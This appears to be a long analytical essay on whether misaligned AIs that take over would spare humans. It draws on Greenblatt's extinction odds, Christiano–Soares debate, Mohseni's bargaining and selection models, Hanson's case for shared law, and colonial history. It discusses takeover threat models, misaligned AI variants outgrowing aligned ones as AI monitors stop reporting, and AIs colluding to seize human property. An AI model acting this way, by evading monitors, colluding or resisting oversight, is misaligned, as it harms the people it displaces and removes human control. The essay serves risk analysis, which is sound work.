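Greenblatt lists impatience among the cases in which slight care would fail to protect people. At the 5% yearly discount rate used earlier, an AI that waits a month loses about 0.4% of the value of everything it will ever have, which is four million times a billionth. It would lose less than a millionth only if it discounted the future by no more than about 0.001% a year. Patience protects people here because the AI loses the month only once, but it endangered them in the earlier example where machines replaced taxpayers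 on the same land, because the AI gained from their removal every year. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI is also more likely to accept a deal from humans instead of taking over.

An AI racing against others would also give up more by sparing humans, because pausing for a month might lose it a large part of its share. An AI might also neglect to spare them. Human organisations rarely do a good job of small tasks unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt considers such neglect possible but unlikely, and thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might handle such tasks better.

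Slight care also does little to prevent killings that help an AI win power, or killings by an AI that wants people dead. Christiano similarly thinks an AI is less likely to kill people out of pure indifference than people are to die in a conflict between AIs, be killed by a weak AI during its takeover, or be killed because they are in the way of something specific the AI wants, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

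### Care for something other than living people

Soares and Christiano debated whether AIs would care slightly about humans in an exchange collected in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024). Christiano reasons from humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has been able to study. He thinks humans would collectively devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want, and he sees no reason to be confident that AIs would devote a million times less. He argues that minds with many messy preferences have many chances to include a little kindness, and that there is almost no pressure against kindness that uses so few resources. AI systems also learn from people who are often kind, in a setting that rewards kindness to humans.

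He grants one counterargument. If developers kept training an AI on cases where kindness was a serious liability, it would eventually stop being kind.

Soares accepts that an AI could give people an enjoyable future by spending a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in exactly the right way, but he doubts it would spend them that way. An AI might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful wishers might survive the results. It is also unclear what satisfying a baby's preferences would mean, or whether the baby should grow up. Soares also questions the human example. If people met a young alien species, he thinks they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it wanted. An AI could likewise spend its trillionth on an improved replacement for humanity, which Soares counts as killing the people it replaces.

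*Niceness is unnatural* explains why the details might go wrong. Human niceness depends on many particulars of how humans developed it, and a very different mind that developed differently would probably end up with something humans wouldn't recognise as niceness.

Mohseni works out a mild form of this problem. Suppose the AI cares about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, and only a tenth of that stand-in responds to how people are really doing. An AI with a nominal care of 0.9 out of 1 then bargains like one with a care of 0.47. This version assumes the rest of the stand-in is constant. If the AI could increase that part by replacing people with something else, caring more about the stand-in would make things worse.

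Christiano's argument makes it hard to be very confident that an AI would have no trace of kindness. It offers less support for the kind of care that keeps existing people alive, because people's treatment of weaker creatures is a single example and, as Soares says, people often plan to change those creatures. Soares isn't sure he would put his own confidence above 90%.

### Greenblatt's odds

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance of extinction, meaning that the takeover leaves no human alive within 300 years. He expects about half of the people alive at the time of such a takeover to die. He counts someone as dead if an AI drastically changes them against their will, or uploads them in a way they would reject even after thinking it over.

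| Cause | Chance of extinction | Expected or possible deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people on average |
| The AI wants people dead, or something as bad | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry hasn't caused extinction | About 25% of people on average, if industry hasn't caused extinction |
| **All causes** | **About 25%** | **About 50% of people on average** |

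If the three causes were independent, the chance of extinction would be 22% or 23%, close to Greenblatt's rounded figure of 25%. For deaths, he adds 25% from extinction and 26% from the remaining three quarters of cases, in which 35% of people die.

Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that an AI's industrial growth kills a large fraction of people. The estimate depends on whether the AI cares at least slightly about keeping people alive. He puts the chance that it does at perhaps 85%, and the chance that impatience, races or neglect defeat that motive at around 20%, which leaves a 68% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. Including that possibility lowers the chance of failure to about 15% and raises the 68% to 72%. The remaining 28% falls to 25% because a few AIs may not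 want rapid industrial growth at all.

The 85% includes cases in which the AI doesn't care about people but expects to be rewarded for sparing them. It might later meet aliens who would trade for living humans. It might also spare people because it predicts that distant parties it never contacts would do something in return, which is called acausal trade. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save copies of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't think this is what people have in mind when they hope an AI will leave them alone.

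One reader of Redwood Research's notes accepts the reasoning but puts the chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10–15%, including cases where others trade with the AI to secure that care. Most of that estimate comes from possible deals with aliens. The reader sees only about a 1% chance that the AI would care because of its training, arguing that if developers had managed to instil care for real people that survived in a superintelligence, there probably wouldn't have been a takeover. The reader thinks any trace of human-related goals would more likely lead the AI to create crude simulated humans who praise it constantly.

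Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with the reader's 15% lowers the chance that an AI cares slightly about humans, and that this is enough to spare them, from 72% to 13%. Industry would then kill most people in the large majority of takeovers. The 25% estimate for extinction is therefore mainly a judgement about AI motives, and two people who accept the same argument differ on that judgement by a factor of six or more. Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreement about these numbers should change what anyone does, because humans would lose control of the future in any takeover.

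### A billionth is still a lot of stars

The same reader gives an example of how "slight care" for each person can add up. Suppose an AI assigns a value of −1 to killing one person and +1,000 to each star it can use. Killing eight billion people then counts as a loss of eight billion, so the AI would give up the whole Solar System, or even as many as eight million stars, to avoid it.

If human survival requires a billionth of the ten billion galaxies in the rough check above, the AI would have to give up ten galaxies, or a thousand billion stars. That is more than 100,000 times the most it would give up. Even a trillionth would be more than a hundred times its limit. This AI would kill everyone, although it cares enough about people to give up millions of stars.

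An AI that set aside a billionth of whatever it had for humans would spare them. People often give this way, by donating a percentage of their income. Greenblatt says that whether tiny motives are enough depends on the AI's exact preferences. One reason is that a tiny motive is enough only if the AI's care for humans grows with its wealth, or if its other goals matter less as it gets richer.

### How much care keeps people as well off as before

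Mohseni's result concerns a higher standard than survival, that people be at least as well off as they were before AI. Take an AI that produces everything without human help and has nothing to fear from people. Let *k* be its capability and *x* the share of resources that brings humans up to that standard. Leaving humans that share costs the AI *kx* of output and raises the human payoff from zero to 0.63. An AI with care *α* gives weight *α* to the human gain and 1 − *α* to its own loss, so it prefers sharing to keeping everything only if 0.63*α* is more than (1 − *α*)*kx*. The care required is therefore at least

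*kx* / (*kx* + 0.63)

This holds for any way of bargaining, but the requirement is higher if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. The AI then picks the share it prefers, and because the first resources help people more than later ones, it may stop giving them more before they reach the baseline.

| Capability *k* | Share humans need *x* | Care required, at least | Care required if the AI has all the bargaining power |
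|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

In the last row, *x* has shrunk as *k* grew, so *kx* is 1. As long as *kx* stays at 1, the minimum stays at 0.61, however capable the AI becomes.

These values depend on the units. If human welfare ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the 0.98 in the third row would become 0.28, although the AI would behave as before, so it makes no sense to ask whether a real AI has a care of 0.98. The trend is more informative, because in any fixed units the required care approaches 1 as *k* rises and *x* stays the same.

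The trend depends on the AI having insatiable goals. In Mohseni's simulations, 42% of the parameter combinations required a level of care between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none required as much as 0.9 when it didn't. Where independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict were all high, the median requirement was 0.98 with growing goals and 0.51 without. The percentages again depend on the parameter ranges chosen, but the comparison shows that capability affects the required care only through the kind of goal the AI has.

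### Why a billionth and 0.98 can both be right

Christiano says a tiny preference would be enough, while Mohseni finds that an AI may need to care almost perfectly, partly because they measure care differently. Suppose AI expands total resources a billionfold and people need only what they had before, so the share they need, *x*, is now a billionth. If the AI values each unit of output as much as it did when it had only the Earth, *k* has also risen a billionfold, so *kx* is still 1 and the required care is at least 0.61. If the AI instead values its success as a fraction of what it could achieve, *k* stays at 1 and the lower bound falls to about 1.6 billionths. Needing a smaller share therefore helps people only if *k* doesn't grow along with total resources.

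Mohseni agrees that growth reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy people. Mohseni also agrees that the premise that an AI's goals are insatiable could be false. An AI that could get everything it wanted without using people's resources would leave them no worse off.

The outcomes also differ, since people who spent their lives in shelters on a dead planet would count as survivors in Greenblatt's estimate but fall far below Mohseni's baseline. Lowering the standard to survival makes more difference to the care an AI needs if the AI values people being alive than if it values how well they live. Suppose survival takes 1% of resources and the pre-AI standard takes 25%. At a capability of 100, an AI that values people's welfare needs a care of about 0.96 to leave them the 1%, close to the 0.98 needed for the higher standard, because people that poor have little welfare for it to value.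 An AI that values their survival itself as highly as Mohseni's AI values the whole baseline needs only 0.61.

If people also want to keep the ability to correct the AI, the AI must care about them more than slightly, even if its goal is satiable. When the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, Mohseni's bound on the care required is at most *r*/(*r* + *c*), where *r* is the probability that people with full control would correct the AI, and *c* is the weight they put on having control. If both are 0.5, the AI may need a care level of 0.5. The AI has to care more to accept more effective human oversight.

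Mohseni doubts that technology can keep reducing human needs, so it is also uncertain whether they will shrink as a share of total resources. Expansion into space could eventually make that share much smaller. But an AI that hasn't yet left the Earth has only one planet, and people occupy a large part of its useful land. Sparing them would take a billionth of the AI's resources only if it already counted galaxies it won't reach for millions of years.

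## Several AIs: competition, selection and law

Most of the arguments so far treat AI as a single party. If several AIs were each far stronger than humanity, people might escape from one to another, or be protected by whatever law the AIs followed among themselves. But the AIs might also fight, and the ones that left people nothing might outgrow the rest.

### Moving to a less greedy AI

Thompson models a world of equally strong AIs that each control a territory and that no human government can punish. Each AI can take what it likes from the people in its own territory but can't take anything from another AI. Victims of theft can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory.

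Every year, the local AI can steal all the zinc or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals, people move and don't come back. People do better under an AI that skims than they would by moving, and better by moving than by staying with a thief. The AI skims under the same condition as an AI that taxes people who can't leave. The gain from stealing everything, *S*, and the discount factor *d* are as before, but *T* is now the yearly gain from skimming and *s* the yearly gain after people have left:

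*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The condition limits how much people can keep. Its right side is what a skimming AI leaves them each year, and *S* − *s* is the production they could take elsewhere. Suppose they produce 100 a year and could move half of it. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would leave them at most 45. If they could move only a tenth, it would leave them at most 9. People can take their skills to another territory, but not their mines, farmland or power stations, so the threat of leaving protects their work better than their property.

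People must also have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that the rival AI takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If every AI robbed newcomers, moving would be pointless. The threat to leave also fails if the AIs collude or one of them is much stronger than the others, and people then face a single ruler again.

Finally, the AIs must want what people produce. Mohseni considers several AIs bidding to be the one that works with humans. They raise their bids until the winner gains nothing by winning, so humans get the most that a single AI would have been willing to give. At an independence of 0.9, that is only a tenth of the resources, however many AIs bid. In the earlier example, people needed a quarter to live as well as they did before AI.

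Competition among AIs therefore helps people who are useful but have little bargaining power. A single AI with enough bargaining power could push humans below their old standard of living even if it needed them completely. Rival bidders would prevent that, but they can't create demand for work that no AI needs. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, so a world with millions of AIs could still have very few bidders.

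### Races and wars between AIs

In the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calls conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. To win such a conflict, an AI may have to grow as fast as it can or seize resources from people. Growing a couple of days faster hardly changes the total resources AIs will eventually have, but it can give one of them a much larger share.

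Suppose two equal AIs each double in size every month, and one of them pauses for a month to keep the Earth habitable. The one that pauses ends up with a third of the total instead of half. Even a two-day pause would reduce its share by about one percentage point. If both paused for a month, each would keep its half, and by the rough estimate in the previous section, the total would shrink by about a hundred-billionth. An AI with a slight preference for keeping people alive might accept the loss from a joint pause but not the loss from pausing alone.

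Two such AIs would both gain from an agreement to pause. Each would need to check that the other was keeping it, because an AI that secretly continued would gain a permanent lead. If neither AI cared about people at all, they would have no reason to pause even without a race.

Soares replies that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive advantage. If it is easy, the race ends quickly and people face a single AI, with no rival AI to turn to. If it is hard, several AIs compete for longer, which gives people alternatives but also gives the AIs more time to fight.

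The AIs might also stop competing by joining together. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that several AIs could build one successor that combines their goals, or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. It doesn't predict that one AI will dominate and calls this hard to foresee. A merger would end the danger of war between them, along with any protection people got from their competition. If one of the merging AIs cared slightly about people, though, the successor might inherit some of that care.

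### Selection against generous AIs

Even peaceful competition could be bad for people if AIs that give them nothing grow faster. Mohseni models a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share *x*ₐ, and misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and then remove a fraction *σ* of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

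*σq* < *x*ₐ

The left side is the loss a misaligned variant can expect from sanctions. The right side is what an aligned variant gives up.

If the share is 0.2, the penalty 0.5 and the detection probability 0.8, a misaligned variant loses 0.4 on average and keeps 0.6, while an aligned variant gives up the 0.2 share and keeps 0.8. The aligned variants therefore grow faster, and misaligned newcomers die out when there are only a few of them.

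The result changes if the monitors are AIs from the same population. Misaligned monitors don't report anyone, so detection falls as misaligned variants spread.

| Misaligned fraction of the population | Detection | A misaligned variant keeps | An aligned variant keeps | Misaligned variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Shrink |
| 25% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Shrink |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Hold steady |
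| 75% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Grow |

Once more than half of the population is misaligned, the rest becomes misaligned too. The tipping point is lower if AIs get better at hiding. If detection starts at 0.5 instead of 0.8, alignment collapses once 20% of the population is misaligned. If it starts below 0.4, misaligned variants spread from the beginning.

Mohseni also adds selection to the hypothetical path along which AI becomes more capable and more independent. At the start, 80% of the AIs care almost perfectly about people and only 1% don't care at all. Average human welfare drops below the pre-AI baseline 75% of the way along the path without selection, and 29% of the way with fast selection. These figures depend on the chosen speeds and on the assumption that detection gets worse as capability rises.

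Another problem arises when all the AIs care about people to some degree. Each benefits when another provides for people, so an AI gives something only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. Suppose two AIs each have half of the resources, and the more caring one gives people 30% of the total. It keeps 20% while the other keeps 50%, so the other grows two and a half times as fast. Eventually, the more caring AI is too small to provide that much. Mohseni concludes that every AI with substantial resources has to care, not just one well-aligned AI among many.

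The threat from selection depends on how much aligned AIs must give up to meet people's needs. If aligned variants give up 20% of their resources and nobody imposes sanctions, misaligned variants grow from 1% of the population to 99% in about 46 periods, where a period is the time an AI that keeps all its resources takes to grow 2.7-fold. If aligned variants give up only a billionth, this takes about nine billion periods. Selection is therefore a serious threat while people take up a large share of the resources AIs could use, but negligible if that share ever falls as low as Christiano and Greenblatt estimate.

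The model also assumes that a variant always gives away the same fraction. An aligned AI that planned ahead could keep almost everything while it grew and give more away later. People would still need enough to live on in the meantime, but that may be much less than the share they would eventually get.

At present, people decide which AIs spread. Mohseni counts it as a sanction when developers retire a model they don't like or customers stop using one. This selection resembles breeding domestic animals, and it could favour AIs that treat people well if developers and customers can tell which ones do. The danger is greater if AIs come to control their own copying. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor, which would remove the tipping point. But outsiders much less capable than the AIs, such as humans, may detect less to begin with.

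### Hanson's case for shared law

Hanson thinks people should worry less about future AIs' values and more about sharing a law with them. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs neighbours who respect property. If the robots use the same law with people as among themselves, Hanson expects people to live comfortably on income from what they own.

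Several readers asked why the robots wouldn't exterminate everyone. Hanson answered the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. A majority today could agree to kill or enslave retirees and stop supporting them, but this would be difficult to organise. The retirees would hear about the plan early, retaliate and suggest other victims. Their deaths would also disrupt the lives of everyone who deals with or cares about them. Once a majority had destroyed one group, it could more easily destroy another, so everyone would have more to fear.

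One reader objected that attempts to exterminate a group have not been rare in the past two hundred years. Hanson grants that violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore wants AIs to live and work among people and trade and borrow through the same institutions. He expects peace only if they gain power gradually and respect the law at each step. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose for AIs would be a step towards this.

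Fear of being next can deter people from expropriating even a weak group. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive asks why the rest of America doesn't expropriate Alaska. Excluding federal property, Alaska's wealth is roughly $1 trillion, or around $3,000 for each of the about 340 million other Americans. Someone who owns $300,000 would lose by the seizure if it raised their own risk of losing everything by more than one percentage point.

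The same arithmetic applies to AIs. Suppose they seize all human property without destroying anything and divide it in proportion to what each AI already owns. An otherwise secure AI then gains only if the seizure raises its own chance of losing everything by less than humans' share of all wealth. If humans own 5%, the increase must be less than 5 percentage points. If they own a millionth, an added risk of more than one in a million is enough to deter the AI. As humans' share shrinks, they can still be protected if AIs have at least a slight fear of the precedent a seizure would set.

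None of this requires the AIs to be kind. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, also on Hanson's blog, argues that people prevent war and theft on a large scale through commitments and monitoring, with little help from empathy. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. Anyone who tried to organise a robbery, human or AI, would risk punishment long before they had a majority.

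But the essay also describes the safety of retirees as weak evidence for the power of law, because most people wouldn't want to rob them anyway. The treatment of criminals and hated minorities is a better test. The essay suggests that these groups usually fare better than they would without law, but presents this as a guess.

### Hume's weaker creatures

The philosopher David Hume is much less hopeful in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argues that rules of property exist because they are useful. Nobody divides up the air, because there is enough for everyone, and people who loved each other perfectly wouldn't need to mark off their fields. These rules are useful to people who are partly selfish, don't have enough of everything, and can harm or help one another.

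Hume then imagines rational creatures that live among humans but are too weak ever to make humans feel their resentment. Humans would owe them gentle treatment but not justice, and the creatures would have no property rights. In his words, "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." He says this is plainly the situation between humans and animals.

A far stronger AI might not give people even the gentle treatment Hume describes, because he bases it on compassion, which an AI that doesn't care about them lacks.

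Hume's example also shows a gap in Hanson's argument. The humans in it have property laws among themselves, but those laws don't cover the weaker creatures. AIs could likewise need law among themselves and exclude humans from it. Hanson's best answer is that humans already own things under a law they wrote, so AIs would have to break an existing rule to dispossess them, whereas Hume's creatures never had property to lose.

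### When robbing humans would threaten other AIs

Whether breaking that rule would frighten the AIs depends on what they expect to happen next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that an obvious dividing line between humans and AIs is dangerous, because each AI can expect the others to take its side, which makes a seizure easier to organise. The line is also a natural place for seizures to stop, so if no other division is as clear, robbing humans may look like a special case that puts no AI at risk.

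Retirees and Alaskans are safer in this respect. Almost everyone expects to grow old, so a rule that allowed the robbery of retirees would threaten nearly everyone. If Alaskans were robbed, people in any other state could imagine being next. No AI expects to become human, but an AI might expect to become obsolete. If AIs robbed humans on the grounds that they no longer produced anything useful, an older AI would have good reason to worry about newer ones. It would have much less reason to worry if the stated rule was that humans can't own property.

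AIs that are good at making binding promises could agree to rob humans and nobody else, which would remove any remaining worry that one of them would be robbed next. *Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that commitment and monitoring allow peace without empathy, but in this case they would also make it easier for AIs to exclude humans without endangering themselves.

People could try to keep the line between humans and AIs blurred. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that people would be safer among a wide range of AIs and human-machine mixtures, and also if they traded and made friends with individual AIs. It advises against separate laws for humans and AIs. Hume describes a human precedent. He writes that men acting together have always had the strength to deny women property, but that women are commonly able to break up the alliance through their ties to individual men. People might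 likewise break up an alliance of AIs if some AIs cared about them or gained from dealing with them.

How easily AIs could seize power also depends on how many of them are powerful. If millions of AIs share power, a conspiracy needs a great many members and is likely to leak. If three AIs together are as strong as everyone else combined, they can arrange a seizure much more easily, and an AI stronger than all the others together doesn't need anyone's agreement. The total number of AIs is a poor guide to this risk, because a million copies of one model might act together.

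### Who enforces the law

Mohseni objects that law needs an enforcer. Once people can't enforce it themselves, the enforcer is either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint inside the AI being governed, which is a form of alignment. On this view, law moves the alignment problem to the enforcer without solving it.

Hanson's argument also suggests that an AI might punish thieves to protect its own property, even if it cared nothing for people. In Mohseni's model, such punishment would add to an AI's cost of conflict with people and, if severe enough, could protect even people whom no AI needed.

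Law among AIs could protect people however wide the capability gap became. As an AI's output grows, the damage humans can do to it shrinks in comparison, but the penalty other AIs can impose for stealing from humans doesn't have to, because those AIs are growing too. This protection would last only while the AIs enforcing the law believed they would also be in danger if they tolerated theft from humans, and people would have little power to change their minds.

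Such a law would also protect people only through what they own. Someone who owns land or shares could live on the income, while someone who owns nothing would depend on other people's generosity or on a government with property of its own. Even owners could become poor without anyone breaking the law, if AIs bid up the price of food and energy faster than the owners' income grew.

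## Colonial conquest: purchase, seizure and forced labour

European colonists often formally extended their own property law to the people whose land they wanted. In 1790 the US Congress recognised the tribes as owners of their land by barring anyone from acquiring it except through a public treaty. A century later the tribes had lost most of it. This is a bad precedent for Hanson's hope that a stronger party will keep respecting property it has recognised.

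Colonists bought land from weaker populations in some decades and seized it in others, and in some colonies they wanted workers more than land. The United States, Tasmania and Spanish America differ in how wide the capability gap was, what the colonists wanted, what they lost by using force and what happened to the people they conquered.

### Buying and seizing land in the United States

In the 1790s the gap in power between the United States and the tribes was narrow. A tribal alliance killed more than 600 US soldiers in one battle in 1791. The next year Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote that he would rather send troops against settlers who trespassed on tribal land than risk a war with the tribes for the settlers' sake. By 1870 the non-Native population had grown from about 4 million to 38 million, and no tribe could expect to win a long war.

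*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) explains the choice between buying land and seizing it by comparing their costs. *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, in The American Conservative, summarises the model: disputes turn violent more often when fighting gets cheaper, for example when one side has better weapons, and people bargain more often when bargaining gets cheaper, for example when neighbouring tribes accept a tribe's claim to its land. The farming tribes of the East had clear claims of this kind, while the Plains tribes, who followed the bison herds, found theirs harder to enforce.

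Whether settlers buy land or seize it also depends on who pays for the fighting. Suppose that taking a piece of land by force costs 50 in money and lives, and that negotiating a treaty costs 10 on top of the price. Settlers who are sure to win get the land either way, so they will buy it only if the price plus 10 is less than their share of the 50.

| Share of the cost of fighting that taxpayers cover | Settlers' own cost of fighting | Most that settlers would pay for the land |
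|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 |
| Half | 25 | 15 |
| 90% | 5 | Nothing, so they fight |

In the last row, fighting uses up five times as much as negotiating, but settlers prefer it because taxpayers bear most of the cost. In the second row, the settlers still buy, but at a much lower price. A tribe that expected to lose a war might accept 15 for land worth far more to it, because it would otherwise lose the land for nothing.

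Anderson and McChesney think that a standing army moved the United States down this table. Earlier settlers who wanted tribal land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Anderson and McChesney also write, in a passage that Consortium News quotes, that a standing army "creates a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare". In 1866 General Sherman complained that he couldn't see how the army could make a decent excuse for an Indian war.

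Their counts of treaties and battles fit this account. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. An Independent Institute article, also citing Anderson and McChesney, puts payments for tribal land at some $800 million by the twentieth century. Anderson later used a regression, quoted in Birzer (2017), *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, to estimate that the Mexican War of 1846–48 added almost 11 battles a year and the Civil War about 25.

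These figures have two weaknesses. First, Congress ended treaty-making with the tribes in 1871, so the lack of treaties after that date partly reflects a change in the law. Federal officials continued to negotiate some land transfers under other names. Second, many treaties were not ordinary trades. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed away the nation's land in the Southeast, although the nation rejected the treaty. The army then forced the Cherokee to march west, and thousands probably died. A count that includes deals like this one makes the 1830s look much more peaceful than they were.

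### Land hunger, railways and the missing state

The regression dates the change to two wars, but demand for land may also have grown around the same times. The Mexican War brought the United States vast new territory in 1848, the year the California gold rush began. During the Civil War, Congress offered settlers free land and promised a railway company land along its route, some of which still belonged to tribes. A jump in the number of battles after either war could therefore reflect demand for land as much as the army.

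Sources also disagree about when the standing army began. Reason dates it to the 1840s, and The American Conservative to after the Civil War. But the historian Robert Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, describes a much older regular army, with just under 4,000 soldiers in 1794, just over 7,000 in 1834 and about 28,000 in 1874. The army grew about sevenfold over those 80 years while the population grew more than ninefold, so each taxpayer supported slightly fewer soldiers, even though the tribes faced a much larger army. These figures are consistent with the idea that taxpayers hardly noticed the cost, but not with an abrupt change from militia to army.

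Treaty terms worsened before either war. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, used a computer to compare the wording of about 600 treaties and related agreements from 1784 to 1911 and ranked them by harshness. The decisive change came in the 1820s, when the United States was growing stronger relative to the tribes. The end of formal treaty-making in 1871 made little difference. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, a thesis that Anderson supervised, likewise concludes that the government used its military superiority to reduce the prices it paid.

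The dates can be reconciled if force became cheaper in stages, as in the table. The threat of war first lowered the price of land, and open war became common only once fighting cost the settlers less than a treaty. On this reading, the growing gap in power was the main cause of the shift from purchase to seizure, and the way Americans shared the cost of war helped determine its timing.

Demand for land also mattered in its own right. Pressure on Native land usually eased after financial panics such as those of 1837 and 1873, when demand collapsed but the army remained. *European Recessions and Native American Conflict* (Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier, 2022) studies the period from 1869 to 1890, when recessions in Europe pushed people to emigrate. It estimates that immigration combined with railway access raised the probability of conflict by about 46%. Because the recessions had nothing to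 do with the tribes, this is good evidence that an inflow of settlers caused fighting. It is weaker evidence against the army explanation, since railways carried troops as well as settlers.

*Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier* (Allen, Anderson and Diao, 2026) provides more direct evidence against the army explanation. The paper compiles records of violent encounters involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. Deaths were concentrated in California and the Southwest between 1840 and 1870. The study uses the discovery of mines to identify where settlers arrived early, and finds that small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government drove most of the conflicts. The deaths stopped once government institutions arrived.

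California's history contradicts the claim that settlers mostly negotiate when they have no army behind them, although settlers there still had some public subsidy. The state paid for militia expeditions against Native people, and Congress later reimbursed much of the expense. By common estimates, California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in the late 1840s to about 30,000 in the early 1870s. In 1851, the federal government had negotiated 18 treaties that would have reserved about 8.5 million acres there for the tribes, but the Senate rejected them. One of California's senators explained that the reservations included mining land and that the whole army couldn't keep miners off it.

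The economist Thomas DiLorenzo uses Anderson and McChesney's work to argue more broadly that the growing presence of the US government caused the violence of the West. History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010) rejects this claim, and the findings on California are evidence against it too. Anderson and McChesney's narrower point, that people fight more readily when others pay for it, still holds.

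An AI in sole control would have to fight wars with its own resources, so this reason for wasteful fighting would disappear. It could return if there were several AIs and those that wanted human land could make the other AIs supply the resources to take it.

### How many people died in the fighting

Most Native deaths in the United States came from disease, not battle. *Using Power Laws to Estimate Conflict Size* (Friedman, 2014) compiles records of 2,537 engagements between 1776 and 1890, with 25,643 Native casualties and 10,476 on the US side. Casualties are people killed, captured or mortally wounded, including civilians caught in the fighting but excluding people who died of disease or displacement.

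Friedman then estimates the number of unrecorded casualties. In many wars, the number of engagements with *x* casualties is proportional to *x*^(−*a*), a power law that forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The Native figures follow such a line, with *a* = 2.21, for engagements with at least 20 casualties, but the records include far fewer small engagements than the line predicts. Extending the line to these smaller engagements raises the total to about 53,000 Native casualties. The same method gives about 12,000 on the US side.

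More than 40% of the added Native casualties come from nearly 12,000 single-casualty clashes that the power law predicts but that are missing from the records. US losses in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq follow a power law down to single deaths, which supports the method, but settlers' attacks on isolated families may have followed a different pattern.

By one common estimate, the Native population of what became the United States fell from about 600,000 in 1800 to about 240,000 in 1900. Even if all 53,000 casualties had died, battle would directly account for less than a sixth of that decline. But war also increased deaths from disease, because people whom the army had driven off their farms or hunting grounds were hungrier and more crowded.

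### Tasmania

Britain colonised Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, in 1803. By the 1820s the colonists wanted its grasslands for sheep. They had convicts to do the work and little use for Aboriginal labour, so they lacked the kind of incentive that leads Olson's settled bandit to keep his taxpayers alive.

The colonists' advantage was greater in numbers and supplies than in weapons. Their muskets were slow to reload and often misfired. Aboriginal fighters usually attacked with spears during the day, while colonists mostly waited until night, when they could find camps by their fires. But by 1830 there were about 24,000 colonists and at most a few hundred people still resisting them in the settled districts, and the colonists could replace their losses by ship.

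Estimates of the Aboriginal population before colonisation run from 3,000 to 15,000. By 1835 only a few hundred people were left, a decline of about 90% even on the lowest estimate. In the Black War of the 1820s and early 1830s, Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists, and colonists killed perhaps 600 to 900 Aboriginal people. Sceptics who accept only well-documented killings put the Aboriginal deaths at little more than a hundred, but colonists had good reason not to document the killings.

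Killing 600 to 900 people would have removed 20–30% of Tasmania's 1803 population if it was 3,000, but only 4–6% if it was 15,000, in which case most of the decline would need another explanation. There is little sign of a great epidemic before the war. Venereal disease probably made many women infertile, and colonists abducted women and children, which also reduced births. Historians still disagree about how much each of these contributed.

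Force was expensive for what it achieved. In October 1830 the governor of Van Diemen's Land (now Tasmania) sent about 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a line to drive the Aboriginal people out of the settled districts. In about seven weeks, at a cost of some £30,000, they captured two people and killed two. Small groups who knew the country slipped through the line.

Persuasion worked better. From 1830 George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, travelled round the island with Aboriginal companions and talked most of the survivors into surrendering. They seem to have believed that their exile would be temporary. The colony sent about 200 of them to Flinders Island, off the north-east coast, where respiratory disease killed most of them, and 47 were left in 1847. Once the Aboriginal people had stopped fighting, they had no leverage to make the colony keep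 any promise.

The colony's official aim was removal, although some settlers openly called for extermination. In London, the minister responsible for the colonies warned in 1830 that a policy aimed at extinction would leave "an indelible stain" on the government's reputation. The Flinders Island settlement had a doctor and regular rations, but the exiles still died there. The people who had chosen the site and ran it had little use for them. If an AI moved people to a reserve, their survival would likewise depend on whether it understood what they needed and was willing to provide it.

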